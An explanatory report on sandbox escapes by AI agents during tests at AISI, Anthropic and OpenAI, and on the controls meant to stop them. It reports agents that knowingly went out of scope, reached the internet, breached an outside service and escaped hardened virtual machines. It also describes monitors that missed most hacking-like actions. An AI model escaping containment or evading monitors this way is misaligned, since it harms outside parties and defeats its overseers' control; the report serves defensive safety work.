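Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the live September incident, it flagged the agent's internet access within 15 minutes.

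That agent kept running for more than two hours after a person had acknowledged the alert, so a fast alert isn't enough. OpenAI disclosed in November that it has since built Control Room, which can stop further model output from research runs within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each experiment having its own working stop command. Someone still has to decide to give the instruction, and that decision took up most of the time in September.

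### Which measure would have stopped which failure?

All of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments built by an outside partner, so these duties have to apply to partners too. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its practices. A partner could make that commitment and still misconfigure its network, so a careful developer would also run its own escape test in the partner's environment.

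The table lists whether each measure would have interrupted the three patterns. Most entries are judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody can rerun the real incidents.

| Measure | Accidental connection (Anthropic) | Deliberate access (AISI) | Breach through a shared service (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound access denied by default | Yes, if it covers every machine | Yes | Only if it covers connected services |
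| Connections checked before each run | Yes | No, AISI knew the connection was open | Only if the check includes attacks on the service |
| Separate credentials for each run | No | No | Partly, by hindering the first message board |
| Scope written into the task | Probably in some runs | Probably in some runs | Unclear, many agents knew they were out of scope |
| Proof that the task is solvable | Partly, but two tasks broke during the run | Probably in some runs | Probably for many agents |
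| Working way to abort | Possibly, especially in January | Possibly | Possibly for some agents |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Yes, if it recognises the attack | Probably, before the agent contacted anyone | Yes, if someone acts on the alert |
| Same duties for vendors | Yes | No, AISI chose to allow access | No, OpenAI ran the service itself |

Denying outbound access and monitoring runs in real time are the measures most likely to have interrupted all three patterns. They also fail for different reasons, since a network block can have an unknown gap and a monitor can misjudge an agent's actions, so the monitor may still catch an agent that gets past the block. OpenAI likewise calls for several independent controls for each security objective.

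The other measures make an agent less likely to test those two. An agent with a solvable task, a clear scope and a way to quit has less reason to look for a gap in the network. It may still look for one, so these measures can't replace the network block.

### What have the three organisations changed?

All three organisations have adopted some of these measures, but their announcements often mix finished work with plans:

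| Organisation | In place | Planned or unfinished when announced |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Internet access needs a justification | Finer network controls for cyber ranges, live monitoring and better task checks |
| Anthropic | Live blocking in internal cyber tests, stronger isolation for high-risk tests and new practices for partners | Reviews of some high-risk training environments and controls on employees' use of agents |
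| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk code, removal of the package service and wider monitoring of models' reasoning | Company-wide tools for halting tests and fully automatic shutdown |

AISI's August report describes its main technical changes as in progress, with phrases such as "we are building" and "we are introducing". AISI's decision to no longer allow open internet access by default protects outsiders even if the finer controls take longer.

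Anthropic resumed internal and external cyber tests with the new measures. When it scanned transcripts from its recent internal tests, it found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It found that models had used misconfigurations, but none of these led them to compromise an outside system. On 31 August, Anthropic was still fixing the misconfigurations.

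OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists several items under "Changes made" that the company was still developing, including the tools for halting tests. OpenAI does expect people responding to an alert of the highest severity to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September escape, less than a month after the report, showed that both the network restrictions and the procedures for stopping a run were still incomplete.

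On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company would like this documentation to become a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power, but calls that an "aspirational north star". At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework for these practices.

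The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Under them, developers should use their own models to attack the sandbox and every service a model could reach during training. They should also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of a model inside the company or by the public.

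IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The automatic pause addresses slow responses to alerts, which weren't the problem in September.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. He also welcomed a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a safety standards body by early 2027. A shared standard would help outside partners that serve several developers and might otherwise get different rules from each.

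Later OpenAI posts suggest that the company has put some of its plans into practice. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing, which the company's strongest models then attacked. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. These are the company's own accounts of its defences.

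### Does tight isolation make models look weaker than they are?

A sealed sandbox can understate what a model could do for an attacker with internet access. If testers then conclude that the model is safe to release, the people the sandbox protected during the test are exposed to harm after the release. AISI originally allowed open internet access for this reason.

The best approach is to grant access in stages and require a justification for each one. A tester would start with a closed range and add offline copies of whatever the agent lacked. If the agent still failed because it needed something online, the tester could allow access to a few named sites, block the agent from sending anything except the requests it needs, and have a person ready to stop the run. The tester would grant open access last, if at all.

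Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. When a test of an unreleased model requires internet access, Anthropic will work with the outside evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Access then depends on the quality of the monitoring, which is sensible because monitoring has to replace the protection that the closed network provided.

Staged access doesn't settle how to judge that monitoring. To find out how an agent behaves with real access, a tester eventually has to give it real access. Replays and simulations can reveal some failures beforehand, but a monitor tested on known attacks may not recognise a new one. Auto mode blocked only 7% of the actions in the run that looked most like ordinary hacking, and a tester who gives an agent live access would need a monitor that works in that kind of run.

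It also doesn't tell testers when to stop adding access. If a model fails at every stage they consider safe, they still don't know whether it would succeed with the open internet. They can report the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability and plan for a more capable model, or accept some risk to outsiders to get a better estimate. Professional security testers would ask the systems' owners for permission. AISI or a developer could do the same with a few willing companies, but they couldn't get permission from everyone an agent might email.
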